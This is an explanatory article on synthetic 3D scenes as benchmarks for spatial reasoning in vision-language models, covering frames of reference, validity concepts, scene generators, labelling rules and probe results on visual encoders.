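# Synthetic 3D scenes as tests of spatial reasoning in AI: validity and transfer to real images and other languages

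## What is being tested, and what would make the test valid?

Synthetic 3D scenes are computer-generated pictures and videos that researchers use to test whether AI models can tell where things are. A program places objects at known positions in a virtual space and draws the view from a virtual camera. Because the program records the positions, researchers can compute the right answer to a question about the picture instead of paying people to label it. They have used this method in roughly its present form since 2016, first with plain geometric shapes and now with nearly photorealistic streets and forests. They also train models on such scenes. In both cases, researchers hope that results on rendered scenes have some bearing on real ones, but testing and training need different evidence to support that hope.

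### One scene, more than one right answer

In an example scene, a tree and a truck stand side by side on flat ground. A camera faces them from the south, and a person north of them faces the camera. In the camera's image, the truck is to the left of the tree.

Whether the truck is to the left of the tree depends on where the viewer stands. It is to the left from the camera's position and to the right from the person's. If the person walks to the truck's end of the row and looks along it, the truck is neither left nor right of the tree but in front of it.

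A *frame of reference* is the viewpoint and the set of axes that fix what "left", "right", "in front of" and "behind" mean. For "left" on flat ground it amounts to a single arrow. Write *p* for an object's position on the ground and *l* for an arrow of length one pointing to the viewer's left. The truck is to the left of the tree when

(*p*<sub>truck</sub> − *p*<sub>tree</sub>) · *l* > 0,

that is, when the truck lies further along the arrow than the tree does. The camera looks north, so its arrow points west. If the truck stands three metres west of the tree, the product is 3. For the person looking south the arrow points east and the product is −3. For the person at the end of the row it is 0.

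Spatial judgements are *egocentric* when made from the camera's viewpoint and *allocentric* when made from the viewpoint of someone or something else in the scene. *SpaRRTa* (Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms this way. It is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, in which the other viewpoint is always that of a human figure. A model can tell which object is further to the camera's left by comparing how far across the picture each one appears. To answer the same question for the person, it has to work out how the objects are arranged from where the person is, instead of relying on their positions in the picture. Psychologists call this perspective-taking.

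This usage is specific to this kind of test. Psychologists who study navigation also call allocentric representations "exocentric" or "geocentric", which suggests a map fixed to the surroundings rather than a second observer. Klatzky (1998), in *Allocentric and Egocentric Spatial Representations*, complained that the literature had not generally defined the terms well.

Linguists classify frames of reference in yet another way. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates their classification with a ball, a car and a woman. From the camera, the ball is behind the car. The woman faces the right-hand side of the picture, so from her viewpoint the ball is to the left of the car. The car faces the left-hand side, so the ball is to the car's own right. The first two descriptions use a *relative* frame, which takes its axes from a viewer. The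 third uses an *intrinsic* frame, which takes its axes from the car's own front and back. An *absolute* frame, with north and south, causes little ambiguity, and Lee and colleagues left it out of their tests. The descriptions based on the woman and the car are both allocentric in the sense above.

An intrinsic frame needs an object with a front. A tree has none, so "to the left of the tree" always depends on the viewer's position, whereas "to the left of the truck" might mean the driver's left. English speakers usually assume the camera's viewpoint when none is named, though speakers of other languages follow other conventions. Without a stated viewpoint, the question about the truck and the tree therefore has a right answer only by convention, and a benchmark that marks "no" as wrong is partly testing whether the model follows that convention.

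### What takes the test

Most of the models tested are *vision-language models* (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and answer in text. In a VLM, a *visual encoder* turns the picture into lists of numbers, called features, that describe its patches. A language model then uses those features and the text of the question to produce an answer. Encoders for video also track change over time.

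Some researchers test the encoder alone. Kargin and colleagues do this with encoders such as DINO, which learns from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. These encoders don't answer in words, so the researchers freeze each one and train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts "left", "right", "front" or "back" from its features. If the probe does well, the features contain the spatial information, but a VLM built on the same encoder might still not use it when someone asks about the truck.

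### From CLEVR to street scenes

The images come from a *scene generator*, a program that places 3D objects and a camera according to rules, renders the image and records the layout. The *ground truth* is the correct answer computed from that record.

The approach goes back to *CLEVR* (2016), a dataset by Johnson, Li and colleagues. It is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people watching him. Johnson and colleagues suspected that models answering questions about photographs were doing something similar. A model might correctly answer that snow covers the ground only because people who write such questions tend to ask about the ground when there is snow on it. They acknowledged that artificial scenes were not new, since the early program SHRDLU had moved objects in a simulated scene on command. CLEVR added scale and a deliberate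 effort to remove the kind of cues Clever Hans relied on. It has 100,000 images and nearly a million questions. Each image shows between three and ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, in two sizes, two materials and eight colours.

CLEVR's objects are deliberately simple. If any model can recognise a red cube, then a wrong answer about what lies behind the cube is more likely to come from the reasoning. Johnson and colleagues found it hard to generate questions that used "behind" and "left" as people do, so they settled for geometric definitions. "Behind" is the direction of the camera's line of sight, projected onto the ground, and the other three directions follow from it. Every spatial question in CLEVR is therefore egocentric. They also warned against treating a high score as the goal, because a system hand-built with explicit knowledge of the CLEVR world might do well there and fail in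 real settings, so they wanted researchers to use CLEVR alongside other datasets.

Cubes, spheres and cylinders have no front, but later generators added objects that have one. Lee and colleagues placed a human figure in scenes with a horse, a car, a chair and other objects with a clear front, so the same picture supports several frames of reference. In *FORG3D*, Pang and Shi (2025) released a toolkit for composing scenes from people, animals, vehicles and furniture and rotating each object freely. Both used Blender, a 3D modelling and rendering program, as CLEVR did.

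Others used game engines, software such as Unreal Engine or Unity that renders 3D worlds in real time. Benschop, Dauwels and van Gemert (2026), in *Assessing Situational and Spatial Awareness of VLMs with Synthetically Generated Video*, used Unreal Engine to make short clips of two people fighting, dancing or walking in a city street. Kargin and colleagues used it to make still images of a forest, a desert, a snowbound town, a valley with a bridge and an American city. They call the images near-photorealistic and chose objects that are common in the photographs that encoders train on. The tree, the truck and the onlooker could come from a scene like these.

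### What would make a score mean something

Spatial reasoning can't be measured directly, as height can with a tape. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such a quantity a *construct*, a term from social science. The idea dates back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which dealt with traits such as anxiety, for which psychologists had tests but no agreed standard to check them against. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that the investigator ask, "What constructs account for variance in test performance?"

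*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break a benchmark into four steps at which the claim can fail. The steps are a phenomenon (judging where things are from a given viewpoint), a task that stands in for it (answering the question about the truck), a metric (the percentage of answers that match the ground truth) and a claim ("this model can reason about space").

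If the test asks only about the camera's left, a model with no notion of depth could get full marks by comparing positions across a flat picture, and a claim about spatial reasoning would cover far more than the task did. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this construct underrepresentation. It calls score differences unrelated to the ability being tested construct-irrelevant variance. For example, a model that mistakes the tree for a lamp post loses marks for a failure of recognition. If the generator puts the truck on the left in 80 per cent of scenes, a model that always answers "yes" scores 80 per cent without using the image. A regularity that lets a model answer correctly without using the spatial content of the image is a *shortcut*.

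*Internal validity* concerns whether a difference between two conditions comes from the thing the researcher changed. Suppose a model answers correctly from the camera's viewpoint but wrongly from that of a person in the scene. The model may struggle with perspective-taking, but the question about the person's viewpoint is also longer, and if the person is a small figure in shadow, the model may have missed them. Benschop and colleagues guard against this by building pairs of clips that differ in one spatial factor, such as which of two people attacks the other, while the background and camera stay the same. This degree of control is seldom possible when photographing a real street.

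*External validity* is the extent to which a finding holds when the circumstances vary. The guidelines, which concern experiments on people who use AI, follow the psychologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell in listing variations in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. For a test of models, the corresponding variations are in models, scenes and wordings. If moving from the camera's viewpoint to the person's lowers accuracy for the truck and the tree, the finding's external validity depends on whether the same change also lowers accuracy for a cup and a lamp on a table, or in a photograph of a real street.

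*Ecological validity*, as most researchers now use the term, is the degree to which test conditions represent those in which the ability is used. A delivery robot might have to meet its truck in the rain, with the truck half hidden by a row of bins and a customer on the phone saying "it's just past the tree". A test that shows two whole objects on open ground and asks a question from a template represents those conditions poorly. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) point out in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* that some psychologists treat ecological and external validity as the same thing, while others treat ecological validity as a necessary part of external validity. Here, ecological validity refers to the conditions of a test and external validity to how far its findings generalise. A crude scene of cubes might therefore still rank models correctly, and a realistic street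 scene might not.

Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined "ecological validity", used the term more narrowly, to mean the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the state of the thing in the world, which is a property of the cue rather than of an experiment. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of guessing a stranger's age. The ecological validity of a visible cue is its correlation with the person's true age, whether or not the observer relies on the cue.

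In the scene with the truck, one such cue is height in the picture. On level ground, an object whose base sits higher in the image is usually further away. Real streets have slopes and kerbs, so the correlation there is good but imperfect. A generator that puts everything on a flat plane makes it almost perfect, and a model can then rely on the cue more than real scenes would justify. This makes Brunswik's sense of ecological validity, the correlation between a cue and what it indicates, useful here, even though Holleman and colleagues think the modern sense is too vague to settle whether a result generalises. People now usually want test situations sampled from the environment of interest, which Brunswik called by a separate name, *representative design*.

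### Two kinds of transfer

Researchers can mean two things when they say that rendered scenes carry over to real ones. *Score transfer* is agreement between models' scores or rankings on rendered scenes and on real ones. *Training transfer* is improvement on real images or video after training on rendered scenes. Either can occur without the other, as some invented figures show. Researchers give four models, A to D, a test about streets and a test about kitchens, each in a rendered and a photographic version. They then train model A on more rendered streets in one run and more rendered kitchens in another, and test it again after each.

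| Per cent correct (invented) | Streets, rendered | Streets, photographs | Kitchens, rendered | Kitchens, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 50 | 62 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 60 | 48 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 70 | 66 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 80 | 52 |
| A, after training on rendered scenes | 85 | 40 | 70 | 72 |

Score transfer on the street test is perfect among the four untrained models, which rank in the same order on rendered streets and photographs. Training raises model A's score by 35 points on rendered streets but leaves its score on photographs unchanged, perhaps because the model learned patterns specific to the generator. The two rankings then no longer match, since A is first on rendered streets and still last on photographs.

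Models' ranking on rendered kitchens does not predict their ranking on photographs, but training model A on rendered kitchens raises its score on photographs by ten points. This could happen if the odd look of rendered cups causes errors in the untrained models, more in some than in others, while the training teaches A to tell which direction is a person's left, a skill that also applies to photographs.

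The two claims also call for different studies. To check score transfer, researchers give several models both versions of a test and compare the results. They don't need a theory of why the scores agree. Cronbach and Meehl note that an employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a score on the block test may predict something the employer does care about. Similarly, a company choosing among four models for a warehouse robot may not care how well they handle synthetic scenes, but those scores may predict how well they work in the warehouse.

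A claim that training transfers is a causal claim, so it also needs internal validity. If model A improves on photographs after training on rendered kitchens, the gain might come from practice with the answer format or from more training of any kind. The natural comparison is with a copy of model A that has had the same amount of training in the same format, but without the rendered scenes.

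## How does a scene generator produce a labelled spatial question?

A scene generator turns a list of settings into a picture, a question and the correct answer. FORG3D, a Blender toolkit by Pang and Shi, is a simple example. Its scenes contain exactly two objects on a flat surface. The settings are the choice of objects, the position of one relative to the other, the distance between them, the direction each one faces, and the camera's tilt, pan, height and focal length. The same settings always produce the same picture and written record of the layout.

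### From settings to picture

Users choose from 21 ready-made objects, such as a dog, a bicycle and a bookshelf, or add their own. Each object belongs to a size class, and the program scales it to suit the object it is paired with, so a basketball looks larger when paired with a shoe than with a tree.

In FORG3D, the user picks a spatial relation, such as "left", and the program calculates object positions that make it true. In batch mode, it goes through every pair of objects in all four relations (left, right, front and behind) and turns each object through a range of directions. The four relations therefore appear about equally often, so a model gains nothing by always answering "left".

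In SpaRRTa, an Unreal Engine benchmark by Kargin and colleagues, the program instead places objects at random around a point on the map and then works out how they are related. This makes the layouts more varied, but the program has to discard those that are hard to describe in one word. To handle hills, it also traces a vertical line at each object's position to find the height of the ground, so that a camel doesn't float above a dune or sink into it.

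A badly placed camera can hide one object behind the other. Pang and Shi chose a set of camera settings by hand for batch mode so that both objects would stay visible. Kargin and colleagues placed the camera at a random spot and height near the objects and aimed it at the middle of the group. They kept the horizontal field of view at about 53 degrees so that differences in zoom couldn't affect the results.

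For video, the generator also needs a route. In *SIMS-V*, Brown, Ray and colleagues (2025) sent a virtual agent through simulated homes. The agent took the shortest path to the centre of each room and turned a full circle there before moving on, so the video showed every room.

The generator then discards bad scenes. When one object stands behind the other, FORG3D compares the rectangles that enclose them in the picture and discards the image if a larger object covers more than 75 per cent of a smaller one. When the objects stand side by side, it discards the image if they share any pixels. Kargin and colleagues reject scenes in which an object falls outside the frame, two objects collide, or the group is too bunched up or too spread out.

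The software then renders the image. FORG3D's default background is plain, but users can replace it with a more realistic one from Stable Diffusion XL, an image-generation model. The program saves a mask that marks the objects in black and everything else in white, and the model repaints only the white part. The objects keep their pixels and positions, so the label is still correct. But the record doesn't include anything in the new background. If the model painted a second tree, the record would still list only one, and a question about "the tree" would be ambiguous.

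Pang and Shi list how much control a user has over each part of this process:

| Degree of control | Elements |
|---|---|
| Controlled | Choice of objects, relative position, orientation, distance, scale, image resolution, camera |
| Semi-controlled | Generated backgrounds (the user writes a prompt, but the model determines the details); surface textures (the user has to change them by hand in Blender) |
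| Uncontrolled | Lighting and the direction of shadows; the exact coordinates of each object |

"Uncontrolled" here means that the user can't set these things, not that they vary. FORG3D lights every scene in the same uniform way, so a difference between two of its images can't come from a change in lighting. But researchers can't use the toolkit as it stands to test whether harsh shadows confuse a model.

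### Blender, game engines and scanned rooms

The choice of software determines what researchers can change and how real the result looks.

| Type of software | Examples | What researchers can change | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline renderer | Blender | Objects, surfaces, lights and camera | From plain shapes to film quality, depending on the work put in |
| Game engine | Unreal Engine 5 | Objects, camera and movement within a large world | Near-photorealistic at its best |
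| Home simulator on a game engine | AI2-THOR with ProcTHOR (Unity) | Floor plan, furniture, camera and the agent's route | Tidy interiors that look computer-made |
| Block-building game | Minecraft | Blocks, creatures and camera | Blocky by design |
| Simulator using scans of real rooms | Habitat | Mainly the camera and its route | Near-photorealistic, with flaws from the scan |

Scenes made in an offline renderer such as Blender aren't necessarily more realistic than those made in a game engine, even though Blender can spend as long as needed on each frame and a game engine has to draw many frames a second. FORG3D's default Blender images show two objects on a bare surface, whereas the Unreal Engine scenes of Kargin and colleagues have ray-traced reflections and indirect light. Kargin and colleagues chose Unreal partly for its online marketplace of free 3D models. Many of these models are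 made by *photogrammetry*, which reconstructs an object's shape and surface from photographs, so a rock in a synthetic forest may have the surface of a real rock.

Good individual objects are now easy to find, but complete scenes are scarcer. *UnrealZoo* (2025) offers more than 100 photorealistic Unreal Engine worlds, along with people, animals, robots and vehicles to put in them. *Unreal3DSpace* (2026), another framework for testing spatial understanding, still lists the scarcity of full scenes with realistic materials and layouts among its limitations. It also lists the engine's physics, which is tuned for games and often not realistic enough for research. Unrealistic physics matters for videos of moving objects, such as a falling crate, but not for pictures of stationary ones.

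ProcTHOR avoids the shortage of scenes, at least indoors, by generating homes from rules. Brown and colleagues used it with AI2-THOR and added objects from Objaverse, a large library of 3D models. Each home had three to eight rooms and roughly 30 to 50 objects. From 1,261 homes they made 2,507 videos and 203,048 question-answer pairs, or about 81 per video, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how varied the scenes are.

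Minecraft's landscape is made of cubes on a regular grid, so positions are easy to record and layouts are easy to change, but the pictures look nothing like photographs.

Habitat renders scans of real rooms, and Kargin and colleagues describe the results as near-photorealistic. The camera can go almost anywhere in the scan, but the furniture generally stays where it was when the room was scanned. Moving a chair means first separating it from the floor in the scan and then filling the hole it leaves, which makes it harder to create two scenes that differ only in the chair's position. A scan also doesn't come with a list of objects, so a person or a program has to mark which part of it is the chair.

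Scanning a whole street in this way is impractical, according to *Open3DVQA* (2025), a benchmark for outdoor scenes. Other outdoor datasets estimate depth from photographs or measure it with lidar, which times reflected laser pulses. Both methods capture only part of an object's surface and don't show how much space the object fills. *Open3DVQA* uses Unreal Engine instead, where the far side of a truck has an exact shape even when it is outside the camera's view. An object's full shape can affect the answer to a question. Brown and colleagues, for example, ask for the distance between the closest points of two objects, and a small truck's centre may be three metres from a tree while its bumper is only one metre away.

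### Turning positions into a label

The program saves each image with a file describing the scene. FORG3D's file contains the camera settings, the position and orientation of each object, and the relation between the objects from several viewpoints. For each video, Brown and colleagues store a record of what is visible in each frame and where the agent is. They also store the layout of the entire home, so they can ask about an object that has gone out of view.

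FORG3D builds a scene to show one object to the left of another from the camera's viewpoint, so the answer is known without measurement. Kargin and colleagues have to calculate the answer, using a rule based on three positions on the ground: the *viewpoint*, the *source* object and the *target* object. In "the truck is to the left of the tree", the tree is the source and the truck is the target.

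Forward is the direction from the viewpoint to the source. Call this arrow *f*, and call the arrow from the source to the target *d*:

*f* = source − viewpoint

*d* = target − source

The label depends on the angle θ between them, measured here clockwise from *f* as seen from above. If *f* = (*f*<sub>x</sub>, *f*<sub>y</sub>) and *d* = (*d*<sub>x</sub>, *d*<sub>y</sub>), then

θ = atan2(*f*<sub>y</sub>*d*<sub>x</sub> − *f*<sub>x</sub>*d*<sub>y</sub>, *f*<sub>x</sub>*d*<sub>x</sub> + *f*<sub>y</sub>*d*<sub>y</sub>),

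where atan2 is the version of the inverse tangent that covers the full circle. An angle near 0 degrees means "front", near 90 "right", near 180 "back" and near 270 "left".

The labels meet at the diagonals, at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees, where a small shift would change the label, such as from "front" to "right". To avoid such cases, Kargin and colleagues discard any scene in which the target is within 15 degrees of a diagonal. This excludes a third of all directions and leaves each label a 60-degree zone. "Right", for example, runs from 60 to 120 degrees.

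Suppose the camera is at (0, 0) and a tree is at (0, 10), with distances in metres. A truck stands at (3, 11), three metres to the right of the tree and one metre further away. Then *f* = (0, 10) and *d* = (3, 1), which gives

θ = atan2(30, 10) ≈ 72°,

and the label is "right".

Now take the viewpoint of a person at (10, 10) who is looking at the tree. The arrow *d* is the same as before, but *f* is now (−10, 0), so

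θ = atan2(10, −30) ≈ 162°,

and the label is "back". Moving the truck further from the camera soon makes the scene unusable:

| Truck's position | Angle for the camera | Label | Angle for the person | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 11) | 72° | right | 162° | back |
| (3, 12) | 56° | discarded | 146° | discarded |
| (3, 13) | 45° | discarded | 135° | discarded |

The truck at (3, 13) gets no clear label from either viewpoint because the two lines of sight to the tree cross at a right angle, and a quarter turn moves every diagonal onto another diagonal. The truck might get a clear label for a person standing somewhere else.

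Under this rule, forward is the direction towards the tree, not the direction the camera points. These directions can differ by up to about 26 degrees when the tree is near the edge of the picture, because the camera aims at the middle of the group. The label also doesn't depend on which way the person is facing. If the person at (10, 10) turned their back to the tree, the label would still be "back", although most people would say that the person's left and right had swapped.

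Kargin and colleagues chose source objects that look much the same from every side, such as trees, rocks and traffic cones, so that no intrinsic frame of reference competes with the viewer's.

### When "back" means "in front of"

In the example with the person, the truck is nearer to the person than the tree is. An English speaker would normally say the truck is in front of the tree. But under Kargin and colleagues' definition, the label is "back", because the direction from the tree to the truck points back towards the viewer.

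Each description follows a consistent convention. Pang and Shi call the convention *translational* if it treats the tree as facing the same way as the viewer, which puts the tree's front on the far side, and *reflectional* if it treats the tree as facing the viewer, which puts its front on the near side. English speakers usually follow the reflectional convention for objects like trees, though not all languages work this way. CLEVR also uses the reflectional convention, since its "behind" points away from the camera.

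FORG3D saves a caption for each frame of reference. In one scene, a puma faces the left of the picture and a sign stands further from the camera than the puma. The sign is in front of the puma in the translational caption, behind it in the reflectional caption, and to its right in the caption from the puma's own viewpoint. All three are correct, and a researcher can choose the one that suits the question.

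The convention makes no difference to the scores in SpaRRTa, where the probes sort scenes into four classes. Kargin and colleagues could rename "back" as "in front of", or as "class 3", and get the same accuracy. But if someone used the same labels to mark a VLM's answers in English, a model that understood the scene perfectly and followed ordinary English usage would get every front-back question wrong.

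### Turning the label into a question

A *template* is a sentence with gaps for the names of objects. A program can fill many templates from the same record and calculate the answer to each question. Pang and Shi based their templates on 3DSRBench, a benchmark of questions about real images. Some of their questions offer a choice between front and back, some between left and right, and some between all four directions. For a training set, they made 31,986 images and 122,870 question-answer pairs, or just under four per image. Kargin and colleagues train a separate probe for each combination of source, target and viewpoint, so they don't need to write questions.

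Brown and colleagues copied the format of VSI-Bench, which uses videos of real places, so that a difference in wording would not get mixed up with the difference between simulated and real. Their direction questions come in three versions, all of which ask the model to imagine standing by one object and facing another:

- The easy version offers a choice between the left and the right of the object the model is facing.
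- The medium version offers left, right or back. An object counts as "back" if the model would have to turn at least 135 degrees to face it.
- The hard version offers front-left, front-right, back-left and back-right, with the model's imagined position at the centre.

Applied to the truck at (3, 11), these templates produce different answers from the one in SpaRRTa. For someone standing by the person and facing the tree, the truck is eight degrees to the right of straight ahead. The easy and medium answers are "right", and the hard answer is "front-right". SpaRRTa's answer for the same three positions is "back", because it describes where the truck is from the tree, while the medium and hard versions describe where it is from the observer. (Brown and colleagues also set minimum angles for direction questions, so their program might reject a truck this close to straight ahead.)

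Multiple-choice questions also need wrong answers, which are easy to supply for directions but harder when the options are pictures. In *Spatial-DISE*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) used Blender to generate puzzles such as which cube a flat pattern will fold into. Their program creates each wrong option by making a small change to the correct one, such as turning the pattern on one face or swapping a part for a similar one. It renders all the options with the same lighting, materials and camera settings so that the correct one doesn't stand out for an irrelevant reason. It also bases its random choices on the question's ID number, so other researchers can regenerate the same puzzle.

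### Checking the labels

A calculated label can still be wrong, for example if the programmer has swapped left and right or misidentified the front of a chair. To check for such errors, Pang and Shi asked volunteers whether the captions of 20 randomly selected images were correct. The captions described a spatial relation from the viewer's position, a spatial relation from an object's viewpoint, or the direction an object faced. On average, the volunteers accepted more than 93 per cent of the captions in each category. They disagreed with the program only about a bookshelf whose front was hard to make out.

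Twenty images are probably enough to catch a mistake in the rule, because swapping left and right would make many captions wrong. They are less likely to reveal a fault in a single object. With two objects in each image, a random sample of 20 would miss about three of the 21 objects on average. The volunteers also judged existing captions rather than writing their own. People may accept "the sign is behind the puma" even if they wouldn't say it that way themselves, so the check is weaker evidence that the captions match everyday usage.

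Pang and Shi also checked whether the objects are recognisable. They rendered each of the 21 objects in five scenes, with random orientations and camera settings, and used the encoder CLIP to match the images to the 21 object names. CLIP gave the correct names high probabilities. This result makes it less likely that a model fails a question about the dog because it can't identify the dog, but the check doesn't test whether the spatial captions are right.

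A correct label is of little use if the picture doesn't contain enough information to work out the answer. For example, two of the cubes in a folding puzzle might look identical from the chosen angle, although the program made them different. Huang and colleagues therefore had people inspect every synthetic puzzle in their 559-question benchmark and remove any that had more than one defensible answer, had unclear images or wording, or too closely resembled another puzzle.

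In video, the information needed to answer a question may be in frames that the model never receives. Brown and colleagues ask only about objects that take up a minimum number of pixels, but their videos have up to 1,800 frames, and a model may receive only 64 of them. In a three-minute video, that is one frame every 2.8 seconds, so the model can miss an object that appears briefly. Brown and colleagues suggest that future generators check each question against the frames the model will receive.

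## What can controlled scenes reveal that photographs cannot?

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model judges an object's distance by how high it appears in the picture. Testing this requires pairs of images in which the object's vertical position changes but its distance does not. Such pairs are hard to photograph on a real street, where a truck that appears higher in the picture is usually further away, so it also looks smaller and hides less of what is behind it. If the model's answer changes between two photographs of the truck, any of these cues could be the reason.

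*Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) sorted depth questions about existing photographs, taken from the benchmark EmbSpatial-Bench, by whether the further object was higher or lower in the picture. It was higher in 81 per cent of the questions, lower in 11 per cent, and too close to call in the rest. Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest model tested, answered 73 per cent of the usual cases correctly but only 42 per cent of the exceptions. This suggests that the model uses height in the picture as a shortcut for judging distance, but the exceptions may be harder for other reasons. For example, the nearer object might be on a high shelf in a cluttered room.

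Min and colleagues built a corridor in Blender whose floor, walls and ceiling mirror each other, so that an object can sit anywhere around the inside. Two objects stay at fixed depths while the program moves each through 16 positions around the corridor, producing 256 arrangements with the same correct answer. The score is the probability a model gives to that answer, so 0.5 is chance. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, scored 0.78 when the further object was higher and 0.36 when it was lower. Depth was the same in both groups, so height is by far the most likely cause of the difference.

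*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also starts with synthetic images because causal analysis needs pairs that differ in exactly one factor. Photographs can supply some of this control. *MindEdit-Bench* (2026) uses three phone photographs of each scene to work out where the objects are, then tests models on what would follow if one of them moved or turned. But the model is not shown the changed scene, which a generator could render.

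### Clips that differ in one respect

Benschop and colleagues apply the same method to video, using pairs of four-second clips. The clips in a pair differ in whether two people are fighting or moving harmlessly, which of them is the attacker, or whether one walks in the same direction as the other or 30 degrees off. They made 40 clips for each answer, using five combinations of background and camera, and tested four open models with four to eight billion parameters.

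Paired clips help separate different kinds of failure. A model that always names the person on the left as the attacker gets half the clips right but never both clips in a pair. A model that guesses at random gets both right a quarter of the time. Benschop and colleagues recommend reporting consistency within pairs as well as accuracy.

Two of the models, NVILA-8B-Video and VideoLLaMA3-7B, reliably distinguished fighting from dancing. On walking direction they scored 52 and 49 per cent, where chance is 50. In four of the five settings each scored exactly 50 per cent, as a model that always gave the same answer would. The best score, 57 per cent from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is not good evidence of skill, because guessing on 80 clips would score between about 39 and 61 per cent 19 times out of 20.

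The task also depends on language. Under the prompt's definition, one person was following another only if both walked in exactly the same direction, but many people would say that someone 30 degrees off course was still following.

In another version of the attacker test, the person on the left wore red and the person on the right wore blue. The models made fewer mistakes, and Benschop and colleagues conclude that many of the original errors came from interpreting "left" and "right" rather than from tracking the movement. However, the new prompt also described the clothes, so both the picture and the wording had changed.

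Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, avoided this problem by keeping the image and the question fixed and changing only the answer options. They used Blender images of a sphere with a cube or a dog, and picked out 55 cases in which a small model always chose correctly between two directions but usually failed once they added a third. Adding the third direction lowered accuracy by 98 percentage points on average, while adding an irrelevant word such as "violin" lowered it by 17. A probe could still recover the correct direction from the model's internal features almost every time. They chose these cases for being extreme, so the result shows that such failures happen but not how common they are. Researchers could change the options for a photograph too, but rendering gave this study a large, balanced set of pictures with one clear relation in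 each.

### What visual encoders know about direction

A wrong answer from a VLM therefore doesn't prove that the spatial information is missing. In SpaRRTa, Kargin and colleagues look for that information directly in 13 visual encoders. These include CLIP, several versions of DINO, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Another is VGGT, which started as a copy of DINO-v2 and was then trained further on 3D tasks, such as estimating depth and camera position.

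Kargin and colleagues read each encoder's frozen features with three kinds of probe, which differ in how they combine the patches of a picture:

- The *linear probe* averages the features of all the patches and classifies the result. If the tree and the truck fill only a few patches, the background can drown them out.
- The *single-map probe* (AbMILP) learns how much weight to give each patch before averaging.
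- The *multi-map probe* (efficient probing) learns four sets of weights, so one can pick out the tree and another the truck.

They used three combinations of objects, each with its own probe, in each of five Unreal Engine environments. Each environment had 5,000 images for egocentric questions and 10,000 for allocentric ones. They used 80 per cent of the images for training, 10 per cent for choosing the best version of the probe and 10 per cent for the final test. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five environments, and chance is 25 per cent.

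| Encoder | Egocentric: linear | Single-map | Multi-map | Allocentric: linear | Single-map | Multi-map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 56 | 88 | 96 | 44 | 66 | 77 |
| DINO-v2 (large) | 70 | 87 | 95 | 52 | 67 | 75 |
| MAE | 60 | 85 | 93 | 43 | 64 | 71 |
| CLIP | 41 | 59 | 63 | 37 | 51 | 53 |

With the multi-map probe, VGGT scored 94 to 99 per cent on egocentric questions, depending on the environment, and 71 to 79 per cent on allocentric ones. CLIP scored 56 to 68 per cent on egocentric questions and 51 to 59 per cent on allocentric ones. With this probe, all 13 encoders did worse on allocentric questions in every environment, except for CLIP in the forest, where it scored 56 per cent on egocentric questions and 59 per cent on allocentric ones.

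The choice of probe matters as much as the choice of encoder. With the linear probe, VGGT does worse than DINO-v2, so anyone who used only that probe would conclude that the extra 3D training had hurt performance. Size alone does not explain why the better probes do better. For most of the encoders, the single-map probe adds only 769 parameters to the linear probe's 4,612, yet it accounts for most of the improvement.

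VGGT's lead over DINO-v2 also depends on image size. On allocentric questions in the desert, it leads by seven points with images 224 pixels wide and by one point with images 518 pixels wide.

Kargin and colleagues report that accuracy is higher in visually uniform places, such as the desert, than in cluttered ones, such as the city. With the multi-map probe, this is true of all 13 encoders on egocentric questions. On allocentric questions, however, 11 of the 13 do better in the city. The environments also differ in objects, lighting and terrain, so comparing them is more like comparing two sets of photographs than running a controlled experiment on clutter.

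A scene generator can test clutter more cleanly by adding irrelevant objects. Wang, Xue and Gao (2025), in *InfiniBench*, did this with videos of rooms. As the number of irrelevant objects rose from low to high, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 88 to 56 per cent on questions about the order in which objects appeared. On questions about size and distance, its score fell only from 69 to 66. They also raised the camera from 1 metre to 2.5 metres. This improved GPT-5's score for counting objects from 56 to 69 but made almost no difference to its measurements. (They call the counting task "perspective-taking", although it doesn't involve anyone else's viewpoint.)

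Changing a factor in small steps can show where a model starts to fail. In *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026), a model had to compare two pictures and notice that an object was missing from one. It was almost always right with four or fewer objects, but its accuracy fell below 60 per cent with more than 32.

### A camel's point of view

In the main SpaRRTa test the other viewpoint is always a person's, and encoders' training data may include more pictures of people than of most other things. Kargin and colleagues therefore replaced the person in the desert scenes with a camel. Their labelling rule uses only the viewpoint's position, so the geometry of the task stayed the same.

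All 13 encoders did worse. VGGT fell from 78 to 74 per cent, and the top four kept their order. But SPA, another encoder trained with 3D information, fell from 64 to 47 per cent and from fifth place to eleventh. Allocentric scores therefore depend partly on how well an encoder represents the particular onlooker, and a ranking based only on human viewpoints could mislead someone choosing an encoder for other uses.

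Another test used objects that the probe had not seen together. Kargin and colleagues trained a probe on desert scenes with a camel, a cactus and a person, then adapted it to scenes with a camel, a barrel and a different person. They compared it with a new probe trained from scratch on 500 of the new images:

| VGGT, multi-map probe | Egocentric | Allocentric |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier probe, adapted with 25 new images | 83 | 52 |
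| Earlier probe, adapted with 500 new images | 98 | 62 |
| New probe, trained on 500 new images | 83 | 49 |

The earlier training clearly helped, since 25 images with it were as effective as 500 without it. But even with 500 images, allocentric accuracy was well below the 78 per cent that VGGT averaged in the main desert tests, where the probes had thousands of training images. The camel and the desert also stayed the same, so this is a modest test of generalisation.

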